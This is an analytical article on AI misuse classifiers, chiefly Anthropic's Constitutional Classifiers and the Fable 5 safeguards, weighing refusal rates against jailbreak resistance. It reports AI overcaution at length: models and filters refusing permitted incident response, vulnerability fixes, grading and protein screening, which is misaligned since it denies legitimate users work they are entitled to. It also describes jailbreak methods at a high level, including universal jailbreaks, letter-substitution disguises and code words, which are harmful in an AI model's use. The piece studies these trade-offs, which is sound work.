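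The researchers then added more kinds of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller language model as the classifier. In tests on chemical weapons, this version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant. With a constitution that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so the rate depends heavily on how many subjects a filter covers.

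In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less compute. An activation probe screens all traffic, as in the layered monitors described earlier, and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. This classifier reads the request and answer together, which helps it detect code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals.

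| Version | Traffic measured | Refusals | Extra computing | Attack results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Claude.ai | 44% | – | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than with no filter | 23.7% | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded |
| 2026 version | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 | 0.05% | About 1% | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |

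At a rate of 0.05%, the 2026 version would refuse 500 of every million requests. The probe would flag 55,000 of the million, and the second stage would let 54,500 of those through. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate in a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real requests in the background.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different traffic, and one counts conversations while the other counts queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for an older type of filter on production traffic, and compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate versions had even lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The largest gain was in computing, since the final version needs only 3.5% as much computation as the older type.

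The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate. The difference is probably small. If ten queries in a million were harmful and the filter caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would still be false alarms.

The evidence that the 2026 version is harder to attack is weaker than the rates suggest. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older type. If the two were equally easy to break, the new version would still do at least this well about one time in seven.

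### How a low overall rate can hide concentrated harm

Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests come from people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security analysts. If all 500 refusals fall on this group, the filter blocks half of their requests, but the overall refusal rate is still 0.05% and most other users would never notice the filter.

Real filters show this pattern. The 2025 chemical-weapons filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in ordinary conversations but by 3.4 points in conversations about chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam-style test and 26% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks, so the classifier's weakness in advanced chemistry explains some of the false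 alarms. In the 2026 work, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Classifiers can also learn misleading patterns from their training examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied models trained to reject prompt injections, which often come late in a prompt. They gave the models two harmless questions at once. After the training, one model refused 90% of the second questions, up from 4% before it, but only 6% of the first questions. Words common in attacks, such as "sudo" and "override", also caused false refusals. Misuse filters have a different purpose from these defences, but they could learn similar shortcuts from their own examples and wrongly block security analysts, who routinely use the vocabulary of attacks.

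Safety researchers run into refusals too. In Anthropic's public contest, Claude graded whether each answer was detailed enough to be harmful. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Most users ran the grader again, but an automated experiment with the same problem could lose data without anyone noticing.

Some blocks that frustrate professionals are correct by the filter's own definition. Anthropic has published what the cybersecurity filter on its Claude Fable 5 model should block. It lists incident response and malware analysis as harmless uses, so blocking them is a mistake. But the filter is meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Blocking an honest tester is therefore a true alarm, though an unwanted one, like the benign triggers in security centres. A more accurate classifier would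 not remove it, because a criminal could make the same request.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small number of approved organisations.

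Anthropic deliberately made the filters strict. They block a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless, and the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's figure that the filters activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a filter that independently flagged 0.05% of queries would flag at least one in about 5% of 100-query sessions. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects, and the average can hide large differences between users, since a security analyst may be blocked in nearly every session and a novelist in none.

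Individual accounts indicate who was affected, but not how often. CSO, a magazine for security executives, reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute tried routine incident response and forensic tasks on Fable 5, and the system sent them to Opus 4.8. All of these tasks appear to be on Anthropic's list of harmless uses.

A more serious case followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based language model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, delayed Hugging Face's response. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay was. Few organisations could have switched as quickly, because Hugging Face's business is hosting such models.

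In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it before it finished the fix, even though Anthropic lists fixing known vulnerabilities as a harmless use. The engineer completed the repair with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

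Fable 5 also launched with a filter on requests about developing advanced language models, and at first users could not tell when it had been triggered. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a hidden filter is harder for attackers to probe, so it can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic then made the filter visible and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". A user who doesn't know about a false alarm may trust a worse answer instead of rephrasing the request or trying another tool.

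In early July, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. But in August, it rewrote the biology constitution and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the September release, Fable 5.1, would interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often for cybersecurity reasons.

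Both reductions count interventions of every kind, not only false alarms. A company can halve its interventions by improving a filter or by letting more attacks through. For the biology update, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, a less precise claim than the 85% figure it gives for fallbacks.

### Tests that include harmless requests

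*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether language models can screen proteins for danger, as a biosecurity team might want them to, using 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 ordinary proteins. Two Claude models often refused to give any verdict.

| | Toxin stand-ins refused | Ordinary proteins refused | Toxin stand-ins flagged when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 2 of 43 |
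| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 11 of 29 |

All 200 requests had a protective purpose, so the 94 that Sonnet 5 refused were legitimate. Its refusals were also a poor warning sign. If the screeners treated every refusal as an alarm, they would catch 59 of the toxin stand-ins and get 37 false alarms. The researchers' own classifier, trained for this task, caught 63 with one false alarm.

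The test provides little evidence of how often Sonnet 5 refuses ordinary biology questions, since every prompt asked about hazards. The researchers also queried each model only once per protein, and answers can vary between runs. In an earlier run, Anthropic's usage filter blocked the requests to Opus, so a safety tool that a company builds on someone else's model may stop working after an update.

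Many safety tests use only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show why this is misleading. They disguised requests by replacing letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets, a common jailbreak method, but did the same to harmless requests on matching subjects. These are the refusal rates for two of the four small open-weight models they tested:

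| | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Llama refused harmful and harmless requests written in disguised letters at the same rate, while Qwen could still tell many of the harmful ones from the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would nevertheless rank Llama as the safer model. Few ordinary users write in disguised letters, so refusing all such text may be a sensible policy. But the score for harmful requests can't show whether a model is recognising harm or just refusing an unfamiliar format.

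The same problem affects the attack results for Fable 5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in an internal test where no one tried to evade them. An outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn requests on several kinds of attack. These are strong results, but filters that blocked every cybersecurity request would score the same. To judge the filters, readers would also need their refusal rate on matched requests from defenders.

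### Making false alarms cheaper

Sending a flagged request to an older model hurts the user less than refusing it. Someone asking about a blood test still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A company that reroutes flagged requests instead of refusing them can therefore reasonably flag more. But rerouting doesn't help if the older model also refuses, as techtipsy complains, or if the task needs the newer model's abilities.

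A trusted-access programme instead checks who the user is. This can help penetration testers, whose requests look the same as a criminal's. Harmful requests should also be much rarer among verified professionals, which justifies a higher threshold for flagging their requests. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Verification has its own drawbacks. According to techtipsy, applicants to the cybersecurity programme must wait several business days, show a passport or other identity document, and give up any exemption from data storage. Approval isn't guaranteed. An engineer fixing an urgent vulnerability may not be able to wait that long, and a hospital or law firm may be unable to let another company keep its data. People using stolen accounts and dishonest insiders could also misuse the extra access.

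The storage problem may be easier to solve. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This could let a company check for misuse without keeping customers' data, but it doesn't remove the identity check. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that customers still depend on safeguards they don't operate.

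A developer can also delay a model until its filters improve. Anthropic says this would have held back Fable 5 by weeks or months. The biology update came about two months after launch, so biologists who waited for it lost little compared with a delay, and everyone else had the model sooner. Strict filters therefore look better than a delay, but critics usually compare them with releasing the model at once with looser filters.

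### Strict filters and the move to less guarded models

The argument for strict filters is strongest in biology. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. Legitimate and harmful work can look alike, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, a very large number of false alarms may be worth accepting. Suppose a strict filter wrongly blocks an extra million requests, at a cost of $5 each. The filter is worth that $5 million if it prevents a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster.

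But a single miss rarely gives an attacker everything needed to build a weapon, because the work takes many steps and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that an imperfect filter can still greatly reduce the danger. The same reasoning weakens the case for blocking every doubtful request, although an attacker with a universal jailbreak could get past the filter at every step.

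Critics reply that strict filters mainly restrict honest people. Bianco argues that attackers can download models with few restrictions, or remove the safety training from others, while defenders lose time to refusals. On this view, strict filters drive defenders to less guarded models without hindering attackers.

How well this argument works depends on what other models can do. If an open-weight model can already do a task, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents little harm. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it aims to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but it doesn't always act on it. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its filters, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude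 Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in the report. It still trained the July classifier to block the method, even though this caused more false alarms in routine coding. By Anthropic's own account, then, these extra false alarms did little to limit attackers. They may have helped restore access to the model, which mattered more to most users.

The critics' argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, and Anthropic holds that this is the case in biology. Bianco writes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a strict filter may protect against a given danger only for a short time.

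There is little evidence of how many users leave guarded models. Hugging Face and the engineer at techtipsy both switched to an open-weight model after a refusal, but only for one task each, and neither reports having stopped using the guarded model for other work. Bianco states that state-sponsored attackers moved to models they run themselves after AI companies banned them, but gives no numbers. Those attackers had lost their accounts, so their move wouldn't show how false alarms affect honest users.

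AI companies could measure the effect with data they already have. Requests that score just above a filter's threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, but the filter blocks only those above. If users whose requests were blocked cancelled their accounts more often or sent fewer requests over the following month than users just below the threshold, the block would be the likely cause. Companies would still need to survey the users who left to find out whether they had moved to a less guarded model.
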